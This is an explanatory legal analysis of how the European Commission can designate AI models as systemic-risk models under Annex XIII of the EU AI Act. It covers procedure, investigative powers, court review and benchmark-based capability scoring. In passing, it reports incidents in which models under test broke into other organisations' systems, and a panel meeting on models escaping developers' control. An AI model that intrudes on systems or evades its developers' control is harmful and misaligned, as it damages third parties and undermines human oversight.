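# Annex XIII of the EU AI Act: designating systemic-risk AI models on criteria other than training compute

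## How the AI Act classifies general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which are large trained networks that one company builds and many others put into their own products. The chapter's rules have applied since 2 August 2025. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce them, and it does so through its AI Office.

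Chapter V sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning the companies or bodies that place the models on the EU market under their own names. All providers have transparency and copyright duties, and providers of models "with systemic risk" have additional, heavier ones. Models usually enter the upper tier because of their training compute. The law presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps on a computer). In other cases, the Commission can assess a model against the seven criteria in Annex XIII and move it into the upper tier by its own decision.

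### Which models the rules reach

The Commission can apply Annex XIII only to general-purpose models. Article 3(63) defines these as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into many different downstream systems, however they are placed on the market. The definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

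This definition contains no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply an indicative one, which does not bind providers but on which the Commission will base its enforcement. A model probably qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable values a network learns) on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP exceeds the threshold but is not general-purpose, because it does only one task. A model below the threshold is still general-purpose if it is competent at a wide range of tasks.

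The compute presumption does not cover general-purpose models trained with between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. Annex XIII matters most for these models.

Two further definitions govern the upper tier. Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat this bar as rising with the field, so a level of capability that put a model among the leaders in 2024 may not do so today. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the Union market. That impact may come from the model's reach, meaning how widely people and firms use it, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In either case, the effects must be able to spread at scale through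 the chain of companies that build on the model.

### What each tier must do

A provider in the lower tier must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (Hogan Lovells, 2024) also lists duties to cooperate with the authorities and, for a provider based outside the EU, to appoint a representative inside it. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, under certain conditions.

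The upper tier adds four duties under Article 55:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model under standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, according to the text in Prighter's *Article 55*. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm.
- **Risk mitigation.** It must assess and reduce systemic risks at Union level, whether they stem from the model's development, its sale or its use.
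- **Incident reporting.** It must monitor, report and address serious incidents.
- **Cybersecurity.** It must protect the model and the physical infrastructure behind it.

The Commission expects providers to keep assessing and mitigating risk throughout a model's life, which it counts from the start of the large pre-training run rather than from release. Providers of systemic-risk models also lose the open-source exemption. If a company's open-source model is designated, the company must therefore meet the four duties above and the documentation requirements it was previously exempt from.

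### Four ways into the upper tier

Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model is classified as having systemic risk if it meets either condition (a) or condition (b). In practice there are four routes to this classification, because a model trained with enough compute is presumed to meet condition (a), and a sentence in Article 52 covers models whose providers fail to notify the Commission.

Under condition (a), as worded in the Commission's online edition of *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act specifies no benchmarks or scores, leaving them to delegated acts (binding measures by which the Commission amends or supplements parts of a law). The Commission had adopted no such act when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. According to a footnote in the guidelines,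 until it adopts one, only compute thresholds trigger a provider's duty to notify. One threshold applies to training a model, and another to companies that modify somebody else's high-impact model. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best in the world would have high-impact capabilities on an ordinary reading of Article 3(64), but on the Commission's reading its provider would have nothing to notify.

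**The compute presumption.** Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. This total includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to Recital 111 (one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the law's articles). The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training starts, since developers budget compute in advance. When it notifies, the provider may argue that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission will not accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason. Even if the provider succeeds, the Commission may still designate the model later on the Annex XIII criteria, according to the guidelines.

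The last sentence of Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model "presenting systemic risks of which it has not been notified" (*Article 52*, Commission edition). Those words could cover almost any risky model, but in its guidelines the Commission reads them more narrowly, as a remedy against a provider that broke its duty to report a model that met condition (a). The provider may be fined, and its upper-tier duties apply retroactively from the moment the model met the condition.

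Condition (b) covers a model that the Commission finds to have "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to high-impact capabilities, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It can do so even if the provider has done nothing wrong, and the provider's new duties start only when it learns of the decision.

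Condition (b) refers to capabilities "or an impact", and Recital 111 likewise describes a model as systemic if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Article 3(65), however, defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities. A very popular model with middling capabilities therefore fits the first two texts better than the third, and this tension matters when the Commission decides what counts as equivalent under condition (b).

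### The seven criteria

Annex XIII opens by instructing the Commission to take the following points into account when it judges equivalence.

| Point | Criterion | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | How large the model is |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens | How much the model learned from, and how good the material was; a token is a word or a fragment of one |
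| (c) | Computation used for training, in FLOP or as indicated by estimated cost, time or energy | How much arithmetic the training took, or an estimate from the bill, the calendar or the power meter |
| (d) | Input and output modalities, state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, and specific types of input and output such as biological sequences | What kinds of material the model takes in and produces, and how it compares with the best of its kind |
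| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including the number of tasks without additional training, adaptability to new and distinct tasks, level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools the model can access | What the model can do, on its own and with other software |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market due to reach, which the law presumes at 10,000 registered business users established in the EU | How many firms have the model available to them |
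| (g) | Number of registered end-users | How many individual accounts there are; the Annex sets no figure |

Only point (c) concerns compute, but points (a) and (b) are closely related to it. The Commission says it prefers compute because compute combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into one figure, typically proportional to their product. A designation based on (a), (b) and (c) together would therefore come close to counting the same fact three times, except that (b) also refers to the quality of the data. A model that is strong for its size, the most likely candidate for this route, would tend to look unremarkable on all three points, so the case for designating it would have to come from points (d) to (g).

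The example of biological sequences in point (d) most plausibly covers a broad model that also works with biological data. The example suggests that the legislators had models of proteins or DNA in mind, but a model that handles only such sequences would probably not be general-purpose. The Commission's guidelines exclude narrow models of weather patterns and physical systems for the same reason.

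Under point (f), a model with at least 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high market impact. This does not by itself place the model in the systemic-risk tier, whereas training compute above 10^25 FLOP presumptively does. The Annex does not assign weights to its seven points or specify how many a model must meet, and Recital 111 calls only for an "overall assessment".

The evidence for the seven points is also uneven. Annex XI, which lists what technical documentation must contain, requires every provider to record its model's parameters, modalities, training data and compute, but it requires evaluation results only for models already in the upper tier. The AI Office can therefore ask a lower-tier provider for existing documentation on points (a) to (d), unless the open-source exemption applies. That documentation does not include test scores for point (e) or user numbers for points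 (f) and (g).

### Where autonomy sits in the list

Annex XIII lists autonomy, scalability and tool access within point (e), alongside the number of tasks and adaptability, after the words "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities". Summaries sometimes present autonomy, scalability and tool access as separate criteria. Recital 111, by contrast, gives the training data, the number of business and end users, the modalities, the "level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools as separate examples of the criteria. That list does not include parameters, compute or benchmarks.

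Where the Annex and the recital diverge, the Annex prevails, because recitals help to interpret EU legislation but cannot override its operative text. The difference may be modest in practice, since the Commission must take point (e) into account and can therefore always cite autonomy as a ground. But it has to present autonomy as part of a judgement about capabilities, preferably with test results. Tools are harder to present this way, because access to a web browser or a code interpreter depends on how the provider sets up the model and can be established without a benchmark.

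### How the list came about, and whether it has changed

The Commission's original 2021 draft had no rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary on the Act, links their later inclusion to the rapid spread of generative AI. The present two-tier scheme took shape in the final negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. The two reached political agreement in December 2023. According to Recital 111 of the adopted text, the legislators added individual designation "to complement" the compute threshold.

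The current text is the version consolidated on 27 July 2026, the day an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect. The law postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems and rewrote many other provisions, but it did not change Articles 51 to 55 or the definitions in Article 3(63) to (65). It amended Annexes I and VIII and added Annex XIV, but left Annex XIII unchanged. The older copy in Prighter's *Annex XIII* matches, word for word, the version in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke and dated 30 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) confirms that the dates for the general-purpose duties also stayed the same.

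Article 52(4) lets the Commission amend Annex XIII by delegated act, "specifying and updating the criteria", without a new law, and the Omnibus preserved that power. The power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can revoke the power, or block a particular delegated act within three months of receiving it. Making autonomy a separate point with its own threshold would arguably count as "specifying", and would not require changing the 10^25 figure in Article 51.

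## How a designation is opened, investigated and reviewed

Article 52(4) covers designation on the Annex XIII criteria in a single sentence, under which the Commission "may designate" a model. The European Commission's edition of Article 52 sets no deadline, opening notice or hearing for these cases, although it gives models above the compute threshold a deadline and a right of reply. The remaining steps come from Articles 90 to 94, two implementing regulations (detailed rules that the Commission adopts for applying a law) and general EU law. Most of these provisions are designed to enforce duties that a provider already has, and they work less well when the AI Office wants to find out whether a provider should have more duties.

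### Opening the case

The Commission can open a designation on its own initiative, and Article 52(4) requires no particular event first. In practice, the AI Office needs leads. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. According to a legal note on Mondaq, Article 89(2) also lets those companies file a formal complaint that a model provider has infringed the Act. But a company with a strong model below the compute threshold may have infringed nothing, so a formal complaint would not be appropriate, even if it contained useful facts.

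The word "may" also leaves the Commission free to do nothing. No rule requires the AI Office to announce when it has examined a model and taken no further action, so outsiders cannot distinguish such a model from one it never examined.

The other starting point is a qualified alert from the scientific panel. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. The Commission's page on the panel lists capability evaluation, cyber offence and compute measurement among the members' fields. Members may not work for a provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence.

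The panel's procedure is in the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). Members can decide to prepare an alert at any time without waiting for a request. Sending it takes a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 of 60, and not merely a majority of those who vote. The panel's own rules may allow a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must give reasons for the alert and include at least:

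- the provider's point of contact;
- a description of the relevant facts and the panel's reasons;
- any other information the panel considers relevant, including material it gathered itself.

The panel may have no obvious contact to name for a foreign open-source developer, because Article 54 exempts providers of open-source models from appointing a representative in the EU unless the model is classified as posing systemic risk.

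Once the alert is complete, the AI Office has two weeks to process it. If it asks for more information, the two weeks start when it receives the answer. It must either launch a measure under Articles 91 to 93 (an information request, an evaluation or a demand for corrective action) or close the alert. Because designation is not one of these measures, the regulation, read literally, would require the AI Office to close an alert that argued only for classification, even if the Commission then designated the model.

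An alert can therefore fail without the public knowing. The regulation requires the AI Office to give reasons when it refuses a panel request for information, but not when it closes an alert. The panel's secretariat must publish opinions and recommendations, but the regulation does not include alerts in that list. Members are paid only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so they receive nothing for an alert they prepare on their own initiative. The most likely public sign of an alert would be a thematic hearing, which the chair can ask for when three members want one. The Commission must publish the hearing's conclusions. The Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, records a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping their developers' control, but no alert.

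### A cross-reference that does not fit

Article 90 allows the panel to send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or meets the classification conditions in Article 51 (point (b)). Article 52(4) refers only to point (a), although one would expect it to refer to point (b), or to both, since designation is a form of classification.

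The literal reading has some support. Article 51(1)(b) makes a Commission decision part of the condition, so a model that the Commission has not yet designated cannot strictly meet it. An alert that a model "meets the conditions" would then mainly concern models with high-impact capabilities whose providers had failed to notify, and the Commission has a separate power over those models under Article 52(1). Alerts in Annex XIII cases would have to rely on the risk ground.

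But the risk ground is the wrong test for an Annex XIII case. The panel must identify a concrete danger to issue a risk alert, whereas designation depends on whether a model's capabilities or impact equal those of the most advanced models. A modest model that gives unusual help with one kind of attack could therefore justify a risk alert without meeting the test for designation. A model that equals the leaders overall might meet that test even if the panel could not yet identify any danger it poses.

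Other parts of the Act also count against the literal reading. Recital 113 (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*) describes alerts as a way to tell the AI Office about models it should possibly classify as systemic-risk models. Article 51(1)(b) mentions qualified alerts without specifying a ground. The Future of Life Institute's explainer *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) treats alerts on either ground as possible routes to designation.

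The reference to point (a) is probably a drafting slip, like the one in Article 91(3), which cites Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks. That paragraph covers choosing experts, and the Commission's regulation on the panel instead cites Article 68(3), which lists the tasks.

This makes little practical difference, because the Commission can always designate a model on its own initiative. The panel can also avoid the problem by citing both grounds in its alert. If an alert cited only point (b) and the Commission named that alert as the legal basis for designation, the provider would have a technical objection. The Commission could prevent this by stating in the decision that it is acting on its own initiative.

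### What evidence the Commission can demand

The Act gives the Commission strong investigative powers over general-purpose models, but it ties most of them to purposes other than classification.

| Power | Purpose in the text | Does it reach a model outside the upper tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Information request, Article 91(1) | Assessing whether the provider complies with the Act | Yes for existing documentation; doubtful for test scores and user numbers |
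| Information request for the panel, Article 91(3) | The scientific panel's tasks | Yes, because advice on classification is one of those tasks |
| Evaluation, Article 92(1)(a) | Assessing compliance where the information is insufficient | Only if the provider's compliance with a current duty is in doubt |
| Evaluation, Article 92(1)(b) | Investigating systemic risks of models "with systemic risk" | No |

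A European Commission request under Article 91 must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider must answer, and according to Mondaq, ignoring a request or giving misleading answers risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states, and lets the Commission demand access to the model to do so. Under the Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, in force since 10 August 2026, that access can include the model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the means to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can demand as much access as the provider's own employees have. It may also require the provider to switch off logging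 so that the company cannot track the tests. Outside experts can run the evaluation, and the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

How evaluators should use such deep access is still unsettled. On 27 November 2026, the Commission published a *Call for participants* inviting experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with employee-like access. The workshop covers only models that already have systemic-risk status.

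This makes designation under Annex XIII circular, because the Commission needs evidence of a model's capabilities to designate it, but its strongest means of getting that evidence applies only after classification. The AI Office could reply that assessing compliance includes working out which duties apply. This argument is convincing for a model above 10^25 FLOP whose provider has not notified the Commission, because the duty to notify exists whether or not the Commission knows about the model. It is much weaker for an Annex XIII candidate. Before designation, the provider has no systemic-risk duties to breach and, as long as only compute triggers notification, no duty to notify, so the AI Office has little ground for demanding benchmark results.

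The panel's best legal route around the problem is Article 91(3), which lets it ask the Commission to request information from a provider. The explainer from artificialintelligenceact.eu lists advice on classifying systemic-risk models among the panel's tasks. However, a third of the members, 20 of 60, must authorise the request, and a rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) must show that he or she could not do the work without the information. Only the rapporteur and the contributors on that task may see the answers. The Commission appoints rapporteurs, and an alert that members prepare on their own initiative does not automatically get one, so the panel may need the Commission's help before it can make a formal request.

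Article 91(3) also covers only information, not access to the model. To test a candidate, the AI Office would have to buy access as any customer does or, if the developer has released the weights, run the model itself. A customer gets the model with the company's filters and usage limits, and the company can watch the tests. Tests run through customer access will tend to understate what the model can do, which could lead the AI Office to drop a case it should have pursued. If independent evaluators published clearly better results for the same model than the Commission had obtained, that would suggest the Commission's tests had this problem.

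A provider can cooperate voluntarily. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. This suits large companies that already talk to the AI Office, but a company that expects to be designated has less reason to volunteer its best test scores.

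### The first information requests, August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used Article 91 that month. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests for information to 24 August, while the note on Mondaq dates them to 29 August. The later date cannot be right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had said the requests were out. The mistake may come from a LinkedIn post about the requests from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) places that post on the weekend of 29 and 30 August and the Commission's confirmation to the press on 1 September.

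More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. One set of questions covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other covered copyright and transparency and went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues, according to Mondaq. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions on their Article 55 duties, so the AI Office had already sorted the recipients by tier. The Commission did not name the recipients. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier called the letters simple requests for information, as quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*.

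These accounts describe checks on existing duties, and none mentions a search for models to designate. The answers could still help the Commission find such models, because a lower-tier company's technical documentation bears on points (a) to (d) of Annex XIII. If the Commission later based a designation on those answers, the provider could object that the request had stated a different purpose. The Commission could avoid this objection by naming classification as a purpose when it writes to companies whose models look like candidates, but it would then have to defend its reading of Article 91(1).

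The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's security incidents, in which models under test broke into other organisations' systems, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Uuk (2026) also reports the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Incident reporting and security are duties for providers of systemic-risk models, so the Commission can ask such questions without a designation if the models concerned already count as systemic-risk models.

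### The provider's reply, the decision and the list

The procedural rights in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 do not apply to designation, because they cover only proceedings that may end in a fine under Article 101. In those proceedings, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, and the provider can see the case file.

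A provider facing designation has to rely on more general guarantees. Article 94 of the Act, on the procedural rights of model providers, applies a rule from the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, under which the authority must hear a company before taking a measure against it and, unless the matter is urgent, give it at least ten working days to respond. It is arguable whether "measure" includes a designation, but this matters little because Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights entitles everyone to a hearing before an individual measure that would affect them adversely, and to access to their file. A careful Commission would send the provider its draft findings, including the test results and the reference model it used. If it did not, the decision would probably show this, because such decisions normally describe the preceding exchanges.

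The EU treaties also require the Commission to give reasons. Those reasons matter more here than in a compute case because Annex XIII assigns no weights to its criteria. If a decision went through the seven criteria and then declared equivalence, it would be open to challenge because the provider could not tell which facts were decisive. A decision would also be open to challenge if it relied on tests of an older version of the model, or on tests that gave the model tools its customers do not have.

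The Commission then adds the model to a public list of all systemic-risk models, which Article 52(6) requires it to publish and keep up to date while protecting trade secrets and confidential information. The text does not require the list to record how each model qualified, or the Commission to publish its decision. Readers might therefore not learn whether a model was listed because of its compute or under Annex XIII. If the Commission wants other companies to learn from a first designation, it will have to publish more than Article 52(6) requires.

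### Reassessment

Under Article 52(5), the provider of a designated model can ask the Commission to reassess the designation once six months have passed since the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must take the request into account but can decline to reassess. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait six months from that decision before asking again.

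The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve, which may give providers their best argument for reassessment. A model that matched the leaders in March may be well behind them by September, and its provider can present the newer models as new facts. An argument about reach would probably be weaker, because a model's user numbers can keep growing after better models have overtaken it. If the Commission had designated a model on both capability and reach, a reassessment would raise the question of whether reach alone can sustain the designation. Articles 51 and 3(65) support different answers.

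Because a reassessment request must give new reasons, a provider cannot use it to correct errors in the original decision. A provider that thinks the Commission misread a benchmark has to go to court, and the time limit for that is much shorter. If the Commission notifies a company of its designation on 1 March 2027, the company has until 11 May to sue (two months, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance), but it cannot request reassessment until 1 September. A company that waits for the reassessment therefore loses the chance to contest the original findings.

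### Review by the EU courts

A provider can use Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU to ask the General Court, the EU's court of first instance for actions by companies, to annul a designation. The losing party can appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Suing does not suspend the designation, so the provider must meet the duties for systemic-risk models while the case is pending unless the court grants interim relief.

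Where a decision rests on complex technical judgement, the EU courts look for manifest errors and do not redo the assessment. But in *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that judges must check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes all the relevant data, and whether it can support the conclusion. An older case, *Technische Universität München* (1991), involved a question very similar to the equivalence test. A German university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope free of customs duty, and the Commission refused because it considered a European microscope to be of equivalent scientific value. The Court of Justice declared the decision invalid because the expert group behind it lacked the necessary technical knowledge, the university had had no chance to put its case, and the reasons were inadequate.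 Any of these defects could arise in an Annex XIII case, though the panel's expertise should help with the first if the Commission consults it on the model in question.

Recent rulings on the EU's two platform laws mostly favour the Commission. The Digital Services Act places heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Digital Markets Act does the same for "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. In *Bytedance v Commission* (2024), the General Court upheld the designation of TikTok's owner as a gatekeeper. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), it upheld the online retailer's designation under the Digital Services Act. Because Zalando could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' offers from those who had seen only its own, the Court let the Commission count all of them, more than 83 million,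 rather than the roughly 30 million Zalando had claimed. Later that year, in *Amazon EU v Commission*, the Court rejected a challenge to the 45-million threshold.

These rulings only partly support an Annex XIII designation. All three concerned numerical thresholds that the legislators had set. Bytedance had crossed its thresholds and was trying to rebut a presumption, so it bore the burden of proof, like a provider contesting the 10^25 FLOP rule. Under Annex XIII, the Commission has to prove equivalence itself. *Zalando* is more useful on user numbers because it suggests that a provider with poor records cannot defeat a count by pointing to its own uncertainty.

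The closer parallel to designation under Annex XIII is Article 3(8) of the Digital Markets Act, which lets the Commission designate a gatekeeper that misses the numerical thresholds. The Commission did this in April 2024 with iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. But that law requires a market investigation first, which the Commission aims to finish within 12 months. The AI Act does not require one, so designation is faster in principle, but the Commission has less evidence on record to defend its decision in court.

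Two 2025 rulings against the Commission bear directly on how it could measure a model's autonomy. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* and *TikTok Technology v Commission*, the General Court annulled the decisions that set the two companies' supervisory fees under the Digital Services Act. The fees depended on user numbers, and the Commission had fixed its method of counting users in the fee decisions. The Court held that the method was an essential element of the fee and belonged in a delegated act. It kept the decisions in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method in that form.

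A provider could make the same argument if the Commission used its first designation to set a general rule, for example that every model with a time horizon above a certain number of hours matches the most advanced models. (A time horizon is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.) Setting such a rule looks very much like "specifying" the criteria, which Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to do by delegated act, and it would bypass Parliament and the Council.

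The argument is weaker here than it was for the fees. The Digital Services Act obliges the Commission to set the fee method in a delegated act, whereas the AI Act only permits one for Annex XIII, which already gives the Commission seven criteria to apply. A decision that compared one model with a named reference model on stated tests, and explained the result, should not need a delegated act. The EU courts also generally accept guidelines on how the Commission will use its discretion, as with antitrust fines, as long as it still examines each case. The risk would arise if the Commission applied a fixed number mechanically to later models without considering their providers' arguments.

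Litigation is also slow compared with AI development. Bytedance got its judgment about ten months after designation, under an expedited procedure, and Zalando waited more than two years. By the time a court ruled, a model that the Commission had designated for matching the leading models would very likely have fallen behind them, and its provider could have requested reassessment several times.

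## Measuring the number of tasks and adaptability

Under point (e) of Annex XIII to the EU AI Act, the Commission considers a model's "number of tasks without additional training" and its "adaptability to learn new, distinct tasks". The Act defines neither phrase. If the Commission relied on either in a designation, it would have to choose a test and defend that choice against a provider who preferred another.

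"Without additional training" has a fairly clear technical meaning. The model does the task from an instruction alone (zero-shot) or from an instruction and a few examples (few-shot), with no change to its parameters. "Adaptability" is harder to define. It could mean how well a model picks up an unfamiliar task from examples in the prompt, or how easily a developer can teach it the task by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised data set. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) counts both as adaptation. The choice affects which models get designated, because anyone with the hardware can fine-tune a model whose parameters are public, while a company that only sells access may not allow it. If adaptability means ease of fine-tuning, an open model is more adaptable than an equally capable closed model that users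 can't fine-tune.

### Why counting tasks settles little

The number of tasks a model is credited with depends on which list of tasks regulators use. Uuk and colleagues compared several possible lists. O\*NET, a US database of occupations, contains 19,500 task statements and also groups work into 300 broader activities. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, has 213 tasks. O\*NET treats recommending economic policies and advising on them as different tasks, so a model that can do one would almost certainly get credit for both.

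Counting tasks also requires a standard of success. A simple autocomplete program could in theory write a complex report, but badly, so the number of tasks it "can do" depends on how well it must do them. Once a regulator fixes both the list of tasks and the standard, developers have a reason to keep their models just under the required number. Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, add that the number of tasks that counts as a "wide range" depends on how finely the tasks are divided. A regulator can reach the same result by dividing tasks finely and requiring many, or by dividing them coarsely and requiring few.

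Some researchers grade breadth instead of counting tasks. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality, with the highest reserved for a system that can do every human cognitive task. Grading avoids the false precision of a count, but somebody still has to decide which tasks an agent has mastered.

Another approach is to use a few varied tests that predict performance on other tasks, instead of counting tasks. This fits Recital 111, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, under which benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality".

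### Turning several benchmarks into one score

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most developed proposal of this kind. Outside experts wrote it for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. It aims to identify high-impact capabilities, condition (a) of Article 51(1), but leaves open whether its method would be a suitable technical tool under that article. It is still relevant to Annex XIII because the equivalence test uses the same standard.

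They suggest a basket of six benchmarks:

- **MMLU-Pro:** multiple-choice questions on many subjects, with ten options each.
- **GPQA-diamond:** science questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes.
- **MATH-level-5:** the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems.
- **HumanEval:** short programming exercises.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** 50 of its 500 real software bugs, which the model has to fix.
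- **MLE-bench:** a reduced set of machine-learning engineering tasks.

The last two benchmarks test a model working as an agent, which is more relevant to autonomy. Each benchmark should be widely accepted, public and general, and should test skills that the others don't. The suggested limit per benchmark is about $1,000 or three days of one person's work. A benchmark leaves the basket when it is saturated, meaning that the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum.

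Hobbhahn and colleagues combine the results using principal component analysis. The scores can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Models that do well in one column usually do well in the others, so the columns partly repeat each other. The analysis finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, called the first principal component. This single number would capture all the variation in the table if the scores rose and fell together perfectly, but only a quarter of it if the table had four unrelated and equally spread columns.

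*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the benchmark scores of 77 models from 21 families. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The paper interprets the first component as general capability because it was roughly a weighted average of all the tests. Within each family, this component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. If this pattern holds, the regulator has little need to count tasks.

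The calculation has three steps:

1. For each benchmark, find the mean score and the spread of scores across all the models. Subtract the mean from each model's score and divide by the spread, so that a test with widely scattered results does not dominate.
2. Run the analysis on the adjusted table to get a weight for each benchmark.
3. For any new model, adjust its scores with the same means and spreads, multiply them by the weights and add them up.

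Because the means, spreads and weights are fixed after the first two steps, the whole procedure reduces to one equation. Hobbhahn and colleagues worked it out for four of the six benchmarks, with scores written as fractions of 1:

Combined score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 − 5.25

GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' scores on it were closest together, so each point better indicates where a model stands relative to the others.

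### The worked example

Hobbhahn and colleagues fitted this equation to 33 models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, only for illustration, and said that by July 2025 OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic. GPT-4o scored 0.439 on GPQA-diamond, 0.735 on MMLU-Pro, 0.902 on HumanEval and 0.476 on MATH-level-5. Multiplying each score by its printed multiplier and subtracting 5.25 gives 1.44 + 1.91 + 1.79 + 1.09 − 5.25 = 0.98. The published score is 0.993, and the difference arises because the printed multipliers are rounded. Any model that scores at least as high as GPT-4o would count as having high-impact capabilities.

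| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.792 | 0.662 | 0.952 | 0.970 | 3.107 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.775 | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.939 | 1.779 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.714 | 0.449 | 0.603 | 0.823 | 1.108 |
| **GPT-4o (reference)** | 0.735 | 0.439 | 0.476 | 0.902 | **0.993** |
| Mistral Large | 0.697 | 0.419 | 0.556 | 0.866 | 0.942 |
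| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.732 | 0.359 | 0.452 | 0.829 | 0.523 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.499 | 0.071 | 0.265 | 0.226 | −2.658 |

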